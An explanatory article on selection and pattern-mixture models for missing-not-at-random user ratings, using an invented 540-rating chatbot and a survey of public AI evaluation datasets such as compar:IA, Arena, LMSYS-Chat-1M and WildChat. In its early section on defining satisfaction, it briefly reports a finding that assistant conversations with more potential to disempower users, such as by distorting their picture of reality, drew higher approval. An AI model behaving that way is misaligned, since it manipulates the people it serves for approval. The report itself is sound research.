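# Selection models and pattern-mixture models for combining non-randomly sampled data, and which of them AI evaluation datasets can support

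## Ratings from a non-random part of a model's interactions, and two ways to model them

Selection models and pattern-mixture models are two ways of describing data in which some outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. A selection model specifies a distribution for all the outcomes, recorded or not, and a rule for how an outcome affects its own chance of being recorded. A pattern-mixture model divides the cases into recorded and unrecorded and gives each group its own outcome distribution. Statisticians and economists developed both between the 1970s and the 1990s, largely for surveys and labour data. The same problem arises in evaluating AI systems, where part of the evidence on how well a chatbot serves people comes from the small minority who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

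### A chatbot with 540 ratings

Suppose a chatbot has handled 10,000 interactions, each of which is one exchange or task between a user and the system. Users gave 240 of them a thumbs-up and 300 a thumbs-down, and did not rate the other 9,460. Only 44% of the ratings were positive, but 80% of all the interactions were actually good. Users rated 3% of the good interactions and 15% of the bad ones, so a bad interaction was five times as likely as a good one to be rated. This factor of five is called the response ratio, written κ.

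| | Rated | Unrated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 240 | 7,760 | 8,000 |
| Bad | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| All | 540 | 9,460 | 10,000 |

The operator's log contains the "Rated" column and the bottom row. The other four numbers are facts about the world that nobody wrote down.

Y is the outcome, 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. R is the response indicator, 1 if the user rated the interaction and 0 if not. X stands for the covariates, which are facts logged for every interaction, whether or not it was rated, such as topic, language or which model answered.

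Y here means user satisfaction, which is narrower than quality in general. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines*, an analysis of how developers at Google used a coding assistant, that a user can be frustrated by a correct response or pleased with a subtly wrong one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI assistants received higher approval ratings when they had more potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's picture of reality. An evaluator who cares about correctness or long-run benefit can use the same algebra but needs a different Y, with its own true share and its own response rates.

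The figures in the example are invented, but real ones can be more extreme. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. Some types of interaction were rated more than 28 times as often as others. The 83% depends on the correction's assumptions. Ratings can also be much scarcer than 5.4%. In the Google logs, which covered about 36,000 turns by 372 developers, Nam and colleagues found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on only 0.6% of turns. The rate was more than three times as high, at 2%, when counted by conversation.

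One plausible reason good interactions go unrated is that a satisfied user has nothing left to do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages and explains that users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Positive sentiment is also rare in the Google developers' prompts, appearing in about 1% of turns, compared with about 7% for negative sentiment. These figures describe what people typed, not which button they pressed, so they support the direction of the effect in the example but are weak evidence of its size.

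The direction isn't fixed, either. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes a survey of music listeners in which most tended to rate songs they loved somewhat more often than songs they hated, and both more often than songs they felt neutral about. About 65% said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song at all. A chatbot with devoted users could similarly have a κ below one.

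### Missing completely at random, at random, and not at random

Statisticians sort the reasons for a missing value into three kinds, under names that mislead most people on first meeting.

Outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR) when every interaction has the same chance of being recorded, regardless of its covariates or outcome, that is, when p(R|Y,X) = p(R). A chatbot's ratings would be MCAR if 540 conversations were chosen at random and the user in each one gave an honest rating. About 80% of those ratings would be positive, subject to sampling error.

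Outcomes are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of recording them depends only on recorded data: p(R|Y,X) = p(R|X). If an interface shows large thumbs buttons beside answers about code and hides them in a menu everywhere else, code answers will attract far more ratings. The data are MAR if the log stores the topic and users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers within each topic. The overall average may still be badly off because it over-represents code, but the average within each topic is unbiased.

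Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of recording an outcome still varies with its value after conditioning on the recorded data. The example chatbot's ratings are MNAR if the factor of five persists among users who asked the same model about the same topic in the same language. An unrecorded variable can also make outcomes MNAR. For example, people working to a deadline may write hasty prompts, get worse answers as a result, and also be quicker to click the thumbs-down, while the log doesn't record who had a deadline.

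Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, stress that MAR and MNAR are always relative to a chosen set of variables. The deadline case would become MAR if the log recorded deadlines and nothing else linked rating to satisfaction. It does not follow that an analyst should throw in every field available, because Mathur and colleagues also show that a fully recorded extra variable can create a violation of MAR where none existed before. (They use a version of MAR that must hold for every missingness pattern that could have occurred. It is stricter than the original definition from 1976, and it is the one that matters for whether an estimate settles on the right answer as data accumulate.)

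Work on chatbots also shows that whether data are MAR or MNAR depends on the covariates. Morandi and Viswanathan describe user feedback as MNAR because dissatisfied users are more likely to give it. Their baseline model assumes that, within a topic, whether an interaction gets feedback is independent of whether it is good, which is MAR with topic as the covariate. They call this assumption strong, and their preferred model relaxes it. The assumption would be false for the example chatbot unless the topics were narrow enough to almost completely separate good interactions from bad ones.

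### Identified is not the same as precisely estimated

The 44% in the example is fairly precise. With 540 ratings, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 40% to 49%. With a thousand times as much data of the same kind, or 10 million interactions and 540,000 ratings, the interval shrinks to between 44.3% and 44.6%. That is a very precise estimate of the share of good interactions among rated ones, but the share among all interactions is still 80%.

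A quantity is identified when the distribution of the recorded data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Miao, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data*, give a test that is easy to apply: a model is identifiable if any two versions of it that give the same distribution of recorded data also have the same joint distribution of outcomes and response indicators. To show that a quantity is not identified, it is enough to find two versions of the model in which the quantity differs but the distribution of recorded data is the same.

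For the chatbot this takes a minute's arithmetic:

| True share good | Share of good ones rated | Share of bad ones rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 15% | 240 | 300 |
| 60% | 4% | 7.5% | 240 | 300 |
| 40% | 6% | 5% | 240 | 300 |

Each of the three chatbots has 9,460 unrated interactions. Users of the third are slightly more likely to rate good answers than bad ones, and its share of good interactions is half that of the first. No test on the log could distinguish the three. The log does show that at least 240 interactions were good and at least 300 were bad, but with so few ratings, the worst-case bounds on the share of good interactions are wide, from 2.4% to 97%.

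One might hope that a richer outcome would help, say a satisfaction score on a continuous scale, where the shape of the observed scores could betray the selection. Sometimes it does. But Miao and colleagues construct a pair of models that should temper the hope. In one, scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and higher scores are likelier to reach the record. In the other the mean is 2, the variance is again 1, and higher scores are *less* likely to reach it. Both use the same standard logistic curve for the chance of recording, with different coefficients:

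- mean 1, log-odds of recording equal to −3/2 + y
- mean 2, log-odds of recording equal to 3/2 − y

The two produce exactly the same distribution of observed scores, so even an analyst who has assumed the right shape for the outcomes and the right form for the selection cannot tell whether the average is 1 or 2, or whether happy or unhappy people are over-represented.

When MAR is false, an estimator that assumes it can still converge, with no sign that the assumption is wrong. Mathur and colleagues show that if every kind of case has some chance of a complete record, all estimators that assume MAR and add no restriction that conflicts with it converge to the same limit, whether or not MAR holds. In the example, that limit is 44.4% if the log has no covariates. Agreement between several such estimators is therefore not evidence that MAR holds.

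### The same joint distribution, written twice

Every interaction has a Y and an R, so the full description of the chatbot is the joint distribution p(Y,R), which consists of four probabilities that add up to one. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it into factors:

p(Y,R) = p(Y) p(R|Y)  (selection model)

p(Y,R) = p(R) p(Y|R)  (pattern-mixture model)

With covariates, each term becomes conditional on X and nothing else changes.

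In the selection model, the share of good interactions is 0.80 and their chance of being rated is 0.03, so good rated interactions make up 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024 of the total. Bad rated ones make up 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.030. Good unrated interactions make up 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776 of the total, and bad unrated ones make up 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.170.

The pattern-mixture model gives the same four numbers by first splitting interactions into rated and unrated. Rated interactions are 0.054 of the total. Of these, 0.444 are good and 0.556 are bad, which gives 0.054 × 0.444 = 0.024 and 0.054 × 0.556 = 0.030. Unrated interactions are the other 0.946. Of these, 0.820 are good and 0.180 are bad, which gives 0.946 × 0.820 = 0.776 and 0.946 × 0.180 = 0.170. The overall share of good interactions is the mixture of the two groups, 0.024 + 0.776 = 0.80.

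| Model | Term | Value | Do the records supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of all interactions that are good | 80% | No |
| Selection | Chance that a good interaction gets a rating | 3% | No |
| Selection | Chance that a bad interaction gets a rating | 15% | No |
| Pattern-mixture | Share of interactions with a rating | 5.4% | Yes |
| Pattern-mixture | Share good among rated interactions | 44.4% | Yes |
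| Pattern-mixture | Share good among unrated interactions | 82.0% | No |

Each model has three free numbers, because every other term is one minus an entry in the table. The records supply only two numbers, 24 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down per thousand interactions, so the analyst needs one more to determine either model.

The models differ in which terms the records leave undetermined. In the selection model, all three are undetermined. The records constrain only products of the terms (the share good times its rating rate must equal 0.024), so fixing any one term determines the other two. In the pattern-mixture model, only the share good among unrated interactions is undetermined. *Nonparametric Pattern-Mixture Models for Inference with Missing Data* (2019) argues for the pattern-mixture model because it shows explicitly which parts of the full distribution the data cannot identify. The biostatistician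 Nan Laird takes a similar view in Ryan's interview (2015), *A Conversation with Nan Laird*. She says that selection models appeal because they let the analyst specify familiar models, but that it is not really possible to test them empirically, whereas an approach related to pattern-mixture models makes the assumptions easier to expose.

Filling this gap requires outside knowledge. An engineer who has watched users for a year may have a sensible guess at how much more likely an annoyed user is to click, which is an assumption about p(R|Y). Few people have direct intuitions about the average quality of interactions that nobody rated. In *Non-standard conditionally specified models for non-ignorable missing data*, Franks, Airoldi and Rubin (2016) point out that the selection rule can be easy to elicit from people who know the application. They use this to support a third factorisation, due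 to the statistician John Tukey, which combines the distribution of observed outcomes with the selection rule. The choice between the two classical forms therefore depends partly on what the evaluator knows from outside the data. Both forms describe the same joint distribution, so Bayes' rule converts an assumption in either one into its counterpart in the other.

The pattern-mixture form also shows why sparse ratings are so much more dangerous than a few missing ones. Subtracting the true average from the recorded one gives

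recorded average − true average = share unrecorded × (recorded average − unrecorded average).

The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* gives a blood-pressure example in which about 12% of readings are missing, and low readings are more likely to be missing. The missing readings average 138.6 mmHg and the recorded ones 151.6, a gap of 13. The error in the recorded average is this gap multiplied by the missing share, so the recorded average is only 1.6 above the true average of 150. For the chatbot, the gap between rated and unrated interactions is 37.6 percentage points and 94.6% of interactions are unrated, so the error is 35.6 points. A clinical trial with moderate dropout can therefore still give a roughly correct average after a wrong assumption about the missing patients, but when a feedback channel captures one interaction in twenty, or in two hundred, the overall average depends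 almost entirely on the unrated interactions.

### Where the two models come from

In a 1973 draft, *Missing at Random*, Donald Rubin complained that most articles on missing values assumed the values were missing at random and ignored the process that had caused the gaps. His 1976 paper, *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore that process. For likelihood and Bayesian inference, it is enough that the data are missing at random and that the parameters of the missing-data process are distinct from those of the data, which roughly means that knowing one set would not help the analyst estimate the other. Inference from sampling distributions requires the data to be both missing at random and "observed at random", which together come close to what statisticians now call missing completely at random (MCAR). When data are missing not at random (MNAR), the analyst can't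 ignore the process and has to model the data, Y, jointly with the indicators of which values are observed, R.

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the bias from a selected sample like the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. Heckman applied the idea to women's labour supply, where wages are recorded only for women who have jobs. His estimator adds an estimate of the omitted term to the regression, and it made the selection model a standard tool in economics.

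Robert Glynn, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin compared the two approaches in a 1986 book chapter. They considered surveys on subjects such as income and drinking, where people who decline to answer may well differ in the thing the survey asks about. They also covered surveys that later reach some of the people who did not respond at first. Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, described the contrast in general form for several variables and proposed restrictions that tie the unrecorded distribution to the recorded ones. Sources differ on where the two ideas originated. Franks and colleagues trace the selection form to a 1974 paper by Rubin and the pattern-mixture form to another from 1977, while *Nonignorable missing data* credits the selection form to a 1976 article by Heckman and the pattern-mixture form to the 1986 chapter.

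### What a second dataset can add

The chatbot's records lack one necessary number, which can come from an assumption or from other data. Data fusion combines datasets collected in different ways to identify a quantity that none of them identifies alone. In *Identification and Estimation for Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Ghassami and Shpitser (2023) distinguish this from the more common practice of pooling data to estimate an already identified quantity more precisely. Adding another month of thumbs from the same buttons would be pooling, and would only narrow the interval around 44%. In their setting, one dataset contains the outcome but is MNAR, and the other never records the outcome but does record a related variable, with gaps that are at worst MAR. They apply the method to hospitalisation in New York in March 2020, when records often lacked hospitalisation status, using better-kept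 data from March 2023 as the supplement.

A chatbot operator might have a feedback form that records each thumbs-up or thumbs-down along with whether the user had to rephrase the question, and a separate usage study that tracks rephrasing in a random sample of interactions but collects no ratings. The form shows how rephrasing relates to satisfaction, but only among people who chose to rate. The study shows how common rephrasing is overall. Together, the two datasets can determine the share of good interactions if, for instance, the decision to rate depends on rephrasing but is otherwise unrelated to satisfaction. They must also describe the same kind of traffic. Wang and colleagues require the related variable (here, rephrasing) to have the same distribution in both datasets given the same covariates, and they leave it to domain experts to defend that assumption.

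## What the dataset records about the interactions nobody rated

The chatbot's log in the running example has a row for every interaction, rated or not. Many public datasets have no rows for unrated interactions, and others have the rows but no ratings. Before choosing a model, an evaluator can establish what a dataset contains by answering five questions:

1. What should the estimate describe: all interactions, all users, or all tasks?
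2. Does an interaction without a rating have a row?
3. Which covariates does that row carry?
4. Does anyone know the probability with which some interactions entered the data?
5. Does any unrated interaction have a later label?

The 80% in the example is an average over interactions. Suppose 100 heavy users account for half of the 10,000 interactions and are happy with 90% of them, while 900 occasional users account for the other half and are happy with 70%. The average over interactions is still 80%, but the average over users is 72%, because nine in ten users are occasional. A company that wants to know how satisfied its typical customer is needs the average over users, and can calculate it only if the log links interactions to users. An average over all tasks is even harder to calculate, because it would include work that no log records, such as tasks people never bring to the chatbot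 because they are confidential or seem likely to get a poor answer.

Rows for unrated interactions show what share of the traffic was rated. Without them, the evaluator has 240 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, which could be 5.4% of the traffic or 90% of it. If the service had handled only 600 interactions, the true share of good ones would be between 40% and 50%, however users would have rated the other 60. The total number of interactions is enough for this calculation, and a publisher could disclose it even if privacy prevented the release of the conversations.

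A covariate helps only if the dataset records it for both rated and unrated interactions. A product might ask for a reason after each thumbs-down, such as "inaccurate" or "too long", but these reasons can't show how the two groups differ because no unrated interaction has one. The text of the conversation is much better for comparing the groups, because the evaluator can run the same topic classifier on every interaction.

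When selection probabilities are known, it is usually because the operator set them. If a product asks for a rating after one random conversation in fifty, each conversation has a 2% chance of a request, but the chance that the user responds remains unknown. Labels can also come later, from a user who complains in the next message instead of clicking thumbs-down, or from paid graders who review a random sample (an anchor set).

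### Four filters between the user and the file

A rated interaction appears in a published dataset only if someone uses the service, brings that task to it and rates the answer, and the publisher includes the record. The response indicator R describes only the rating. An evaluator who models R perfectly but ignores the other filters may accurately estimate only how well a chatbot handles the kinds of tasks that pass those filters, such as hobbyists' test questions.

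When the same interactions pass through successive filters, the probabilities of passing each filter multiply. Suppose the example chatbot's publisher drops every rating given within a minute of the answer, which removes half of the thumbs-down and a fifth of the thumbs-up. The release then has 192 positive and 150 negative ratings, so 56% are positive instead of 44%, which is closer to the true share of 80%. A bad interaction had a 15% × 0.5 = 7.5% chance of reaching the file and a good one a 3% × 0.8 = 2.4% chance, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to about 3.1. An evaluator who corrected the published file using the operator's κ of 5 would therefore estimate that 86% of interactions were good instead of 80%.

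### compar:IA: conversations, votes and reactions

The French government runs compar:IA, a website where people compare chatbots, and publishes conversations both with and without votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user types any prompt and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user can continue the conversation, react to individual messages, or vote for the model whose answers were better overall. The site reveals the models' names only after the user has given feedback. This keeps brand reputation from influencing the vote. It probably also raises the number of votes, because anyone curious about which models answered has a reason to vote, whatever the quality of the answers.

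The project publishes conversations, votes and reactions as three separate files, so a conversation without a vote still has a row with its prompts and the models' responses. An evaluator can work out the language and topic from that text. Some of these conversations may also have a label, since a user can react to a message without voting.

A vote records which of two models a user preferred. This is not the Y of the running example, because people can prefer one bad answer to another. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that comparing pairs may obscure absolute quality. An evaluator can instead set Y to 1 when the user prefers a particular model, and the algebra then applies to that model's win rate.

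By 7 February 2026 the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Dividing votes by prompts (42%) does not give a vote rate, because a conversation can contain several prompts and produce a single vote. It is also unclear whether all 250,000 are votes, since the paper's abstract calls them preference votes, while a later passage gives the same figure for votes "and message-level reactions".

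A vote rate needs conversations in the denominator and voted conversations in the numerator. One snapshot of compar:IA's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists about 406,000 rows of conversations, 144,000 of votes and 90,200 of reactions. If each conversation row is one two-model conversation and each vote belongs to a different one of them, users voted on about 35% of conversations. (Votes and reactions together come to 234,000, which suggests that the 250,000 may indeed count both.)

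A later snapshot of compar:IA's files has about 410,000 conversations and 149,000 votes, a vote-to-conversation ratio of 36%. The vote file had grown by roughly 5,000 rows and the conversation file by only about 4,000, which may be because the project had last updated the two files nine days apart. The counter on compar:IA's website, which has shown 226,277 votes, matches neither the paper's total nor the vote file. The safe method is to match individual votes to conversations over a period that both files cover, then count the conversations with at least one vote.

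Even at 35%, people vote on compar:IA far more often than Google's developers rated their coding assistant. But compar:IA's users are unusual, and the files contain little that describes them. Schools and universities use the site widely, and PIX, a French platform for certifying digital skills, has built it into a course that more than 1.5 million students are expected to take in 2026. Other visitors tend to be already interested in AI. The site requires no account and collects no ages, professions or locations, only short-term session identifiers. Termignon and colleagues say that this rules out reweighting the users to resemble a wider population. The records also don't show why people vote, so a pupil who votes because a teacher told the class to leaves the same kind of record as an adult who votes out of annoyance.

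The site also affects what people ask. Users know the project may publish their prompts, so many are reluctant to enter confidential work. Some type short questions to test the models. Natural science, technology and education make up 32% of the topics, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect use in schools.

Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal data. If it finds any, the project removes the whole conversation, including its votes and reactions. This affects about 5% of conversations. By the formula for the error in a recorded average, losing them can change an overall percentage by at most five points, while the missing votes in 65% of conversations can cause a much larger error. The removals could affect results for particular topics more, since people presumably give more personal details when they ask about their health or their CV. Researchers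 can check this by applying for access to the unfiltered data.

### Arena's releases: one row per vote

compar:IA began with code from Chatbot Arena, a comparison site now called Arena, whose public leaderboard ranks models by users' votes. Arena has released several sets of votes, but they don't include the conversations in which nobody voted.

In its first such release, LMSYS (2023), the group that then ran the site, published 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023. Each row has the two models' names, the full text, the vote, an anonymised user identifier, the language, two content-safety tags and a timestamp. According to Arena (2024), the site collected about 53,000 votes in its first three months, so about 20,000 of them, nearly two in five, are missing from the release. LMSYS says it cleaned the published conversations and tried to remove those with personal data, but it does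 not say how many it removed for each reason.

The operator, by then called LMArena (2025), released about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025. Each row contains both conversations, the result (a win for either model, a tie, or "both bad"), topic tags, a flag for code, and measures of the answers' length and formatting. "Both bad" is the closest result to a Y of 0, because a voter who chooses it is rating the answers themselves and not only comparing them.

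Each row also has a session identifier and the vote's position within the session. After a vote, the user can continue with a new pair of models. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds, and one session produced 118 votes. Averaging over votes therefore gives more weight to people who vote often, while averaging over sessions counts each visit once. LMArena found that counting all votes, instead of only the first in each session, lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither average includes visits in which someone read two answers and left without voting.

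Arena's rule for choosing which two models to show is at least partly known. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) states that the site's adaptive sampling depends only on votes already observed. This makes the data missing at random by design, although labs' private testing and uneven sampling complicate this classification. The rule determines which pairs of models users see, but it does not affect whether a user who has seen a pair votes.

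### The 2026 web-development release

A more recent Arena dataset shows how much a publisher can remove on purpose. In Arena's coding section, users ask for a website, try the versions that two hidden models build, and vote for one. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, selected 6,858 of these comparisons from July 2026 to test automated judges. They wanted clean examples of human preference, and they:

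- dropped all ties
- required both websites to use the same software template and to build successfully
- required the two sites' code to differ by more than 5% of characters
- kept only comparisons in which the user spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes on the websites
- excluded the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and unknown countries

These choices are sensible for testing a judge, but several of them select on the outcome, which is a problem for estimating how often a model satisfies its users. The data contain no websites that failed to build, which are about as bad as an answer can get. The time limit may also remove users who saw within ten seconds that one page was broken. Ties are unlikely to be rare. In Arena's log of text conversations up to August 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between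 versions of the same model. The share may differ for websites, and Chi and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons they started from.

Counts are available for the final step, in which Arena's internal policies allowed the public release of 6,390 of the 6,858 comparisons (93%). The share released varied by category and was 98% for games (1,257 of 1,288) and 87% for brand sites (1,079 of 1,246). An evaluator can restore the original mix of categories by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its category's share. This corrects for the final step only if removal was unrelated to the votes within each category, and it doesn't correct for the earlier steps.

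### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat: conversations without votes

Arena's founders also released a large set of conversations with the votes left out. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. The site was collecting votes at the time, but they held these back until they could examine their quality. (They did use votes to pick 39,000 conversations for a training experiment of their own.)

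Each row has a conversation identifier, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the output of a moderation tool that flags unsafe content. The moderation field, for example, is a usable covariate. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that the same classifier labelled every message, so differences between models can't come from differences between classifiers.

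The row doesn't record which of the site's three interfaces the person was using. One offered a single model, another two anonymous models, and the third two models of the user's choice, so an outsider can't tell which users had two answers to compare. Someone might try to recover the votes by matching the text against the 33,000 published ones, since the periods overlap. A match would show that the user had voted, but failing to find one would show very little, because LMSYS left so many votes out.

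The users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, according to Zheng and colleagues. Almost half of the conversations, 490,712, were with one version of Vicuna, which the site offered by default. Some groups of near-identical prompts look like they were generated by scripts.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. The release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. It includes the model, text, timestamps, country, state, browser details and a scrambled IP address, but no ratings. The publisher held back only 14,743 conversations, or 1.4%, from the public file, for use in a benchmark. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat to study how users' habits develop, and describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as limited in metadata.

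Both services were free and ran at about the same time, but people used them for very different tasks. Coding and software made up most of the questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 62% were about creative writing or help with writing, and 7% were about coding. The classification methods differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. An average over either dataset applies to that service's mix of tasks.

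WildChat's scrambled IP addresses allow a rough average over users, but they are a poor substitute for accounts because addresses change, sometimes mid-conversation. The original release has about five conversations per address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. After the removal of 3,099 suspicious-looking addresses and 677,000 conversations, that version had only 1.4 conversations per address. The paper also reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period, apparently from activity that wasn't conversation.

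### Labels from what users did next

Users can give feedback in a conversation without rating it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to find feedback in users' follow-up messages across a collection of open datasets. The model sorted the feedback into one positive category and four negative ones: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing one out without a correction, and asking for clarification. Another model judged that about 48% of the negative comments would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest were matters of personal preference, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions wanting it vegan. A human reviewer checked 165 of these judgements and agreed with 86% of them.

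The vegan complaint is a good label if Y measures that user's satisfaction but not if Y measures the general quality of the answer, so the choice of Y determines which comments count as labels.

Follow-up labels have their own response indicator, because they exist only if the user sends another message. About 59% of WildChat conversations end after one exchange. If satisfied users tend to leave, as the low rates of positive feedback suggest, the labeled conversations will again over-represent the bad ones.

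Chi and colleagues faced the same difficulty in a companion dataset of games that users had asked a model to build. They turned each complaint, such as a character falling through platforms, into a requirement that the game had failed. They labelled a requirement as working when the user confirmed the fix or never raised the complaint again, and human annotators checked the labels. This produced 323 broken requirements and 89 working ones. The 78% that are broken isn't a failure rate for the games, because the requirements came only from complaints and so left out features that worked from the start.

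A random sample avoids this. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) took WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, removed immediate refusals and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random for annotation. Every remaining conversation had the same chance of selection, at least 21%, whether or not its user was happy. Findings from the sample therefore extend to all the remaining conversations, but not to the excluded refusals, some of which must have disappointed users.

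### Thumbs data inside a company

A chatbot company could answer most of the five questions from its own log. The log would normally have a row for every interaction, with the model version, the time, the text where retention rules allow it, and an account linking one person's interactions over months. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be another column, mostly empty. The company would also know when its interface displayed a rating request, and could see whether the user rephrased the question, copied the answer or came back the next day. It would still have no satisfaction scores for the unrated interactions and no record of the tasks people took elsewhere.

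Outsiders rarely see such a log. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data, and Termignon and colleagues report that smaller companies, universities and public bodies generally can't get access. Some published studies use company data that isn't public. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that outsiders can't download, and repeated its analyses on WildChat so that others could check them. Readers of such studies have to trust the company's filters because they can't inspect the original data.

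The table lists the fields and filters documented for each release. Its last row describes what a well-kept product log would probably contain.

| Dataset | Row without a rating? | Outcome recorded | Covariates | Link between a user's interactions | Filters at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compar:IA | Yes | Votes and message reactions, in separate files | Text, from which language and topic follow | Short-term session at most | About 5% removed for personal data |
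| Arena, 33,000 votes (2023) | No | Vote | Models, text, language, safety tags, time | Anonymised user identifier | Cleaning and removal of personal data |
| Arena, 140,000 votes (2025) | No | Win, tie or "both bad" | Models, text, topic tags, code flag, length and formatting | Session identifier and order of votes | Text conversations with a vote only |
| Arena web development (2026) | No | Preferred website, no ties | Prompt, code, category, record of how each model built its site | None described | Ties, failed builds, near-identical pairs, short and long sessions, Europe; then 7% withheld |
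| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes, all rows | None | Model, text, language, moderation output | None | Votes withheld; personal data removed |
| WildChat | Yes, all rows | None | Model, text, time, country, state, browser details | Scrambled IP address | 1.4% reserved for a benchmark; personal data masked |
| Product log | Yes | Thumbs on a small share of rows | Model version, text, time, interface, later behaviour | Account | Rarely released |

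## What the ratings show before any assumption about the unrated interactions

The example chatbot's log contains 240 interactions rated thumbs-up, 300 rated thumbs-down and 9,460 without a rating. These counts alone limit the share of good interactions to a range, which an evaluator can calculate before choosing a selection model or a pattern-mixture model.

### Worst-case bounds

The share of good interactions is a weighted average over rated and unrated ones:

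p(Y=1) = p(Y=1|R=1) p(R=1) + p(Y=1|R=0) p(R=0)

For the chatbot, the share of all interactions that were good is 0.444 × 0.054 + u × 0.946, or 0.024 + 0.946u, where u is the share of unrated interactions that were good. The log contains no information about u, so the overall share could be anywhere from 2.4%, if every unrated interaction was bad, to 97.0%, if every one was good.

The economist Charles Manski published this argument in 1989, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates the formal study of partial identification to that paper. A quantity is partially identified when the recorded data rule out some values but are compatible with several others. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran had already used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953, but then abandoned them because they were often so wide.

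The chatbot's range is 94.6 percentage points wide, equal to the unrated share. More traffic at the same response rate would not change the width, but each percentage point added to the response rate would reduce it by one point. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives the width for a scale from 1 to M as (M − 1) times the unrated share. If the chatbot collected one to five stars at the same response rate, the possible values of its average rating would span 3.8 stars.

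Chen and colleagues derive the bounds from the response rates, which shows what each extreme would require. The share of good interactions is 2.4% only if users rated every good interaction and 3.1% of the bad ones, and 97% only if they rated every bad interaction and 2.5% of the good ones. Neither case is believable, but both fit the log, so the bounds are "sharp", meaning that no narrower range is valid without a further assumption.

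*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows the same problem in a New York Times/Siena election poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, or about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the result is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The same calculation for the chatbot gives 49.7%, plus or minus 47.3 points, and sampling error contributes almost nothing to either margin.

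### Assuming that bad interactions attract at least as many ratings

Many evaluators would accept that users rate bad interactions at least as often as good ones, so that κ is at least 1. Unrated interactions must then be at least as good, on average, as rated ones, so u is at least 0.444 and the share of good interactions lies between 44.4% and 97.0%. The assumption raises the lower bound by 42 percentage points and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

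Early in the pandemic, Manski and Molinari used an assumption of this kind in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020). By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so its test results alone revealed almost nothing about how many people had been infected. Because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test, Manski and Molinari assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested ones. This put the Illinois infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. The upper bound was still high partly because they allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong.

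The assumption is harder to justify for chatbots, which have no admission rule like the one for COVID tests. If users rated good interactions slightly more often than bad ones, the same log could come from a chatbot with only 40% good interactions, and the range would not include the true percentage.

Covariates don't narrow the worst-case bounds. Suppose the example log divides into three topics:

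| Topic | Interactions | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Worst-case bounds | Good among rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4,000 | 108 | 60 | 2.7% to 98.5% | 64.3% |
| Coding | 4,000 | 96 | 120 | 2.4% to 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Factual questions | 2,000 | 36 | 120 | 1.8% to 94.0% | 23.1% |

The traffic-weighted average of the topics' bounds is again 2.4% to 97.0%. As Dominitz and Manski put it, weighting and imputation are "useless" to someone who knows nothing about the people who didn't respond.

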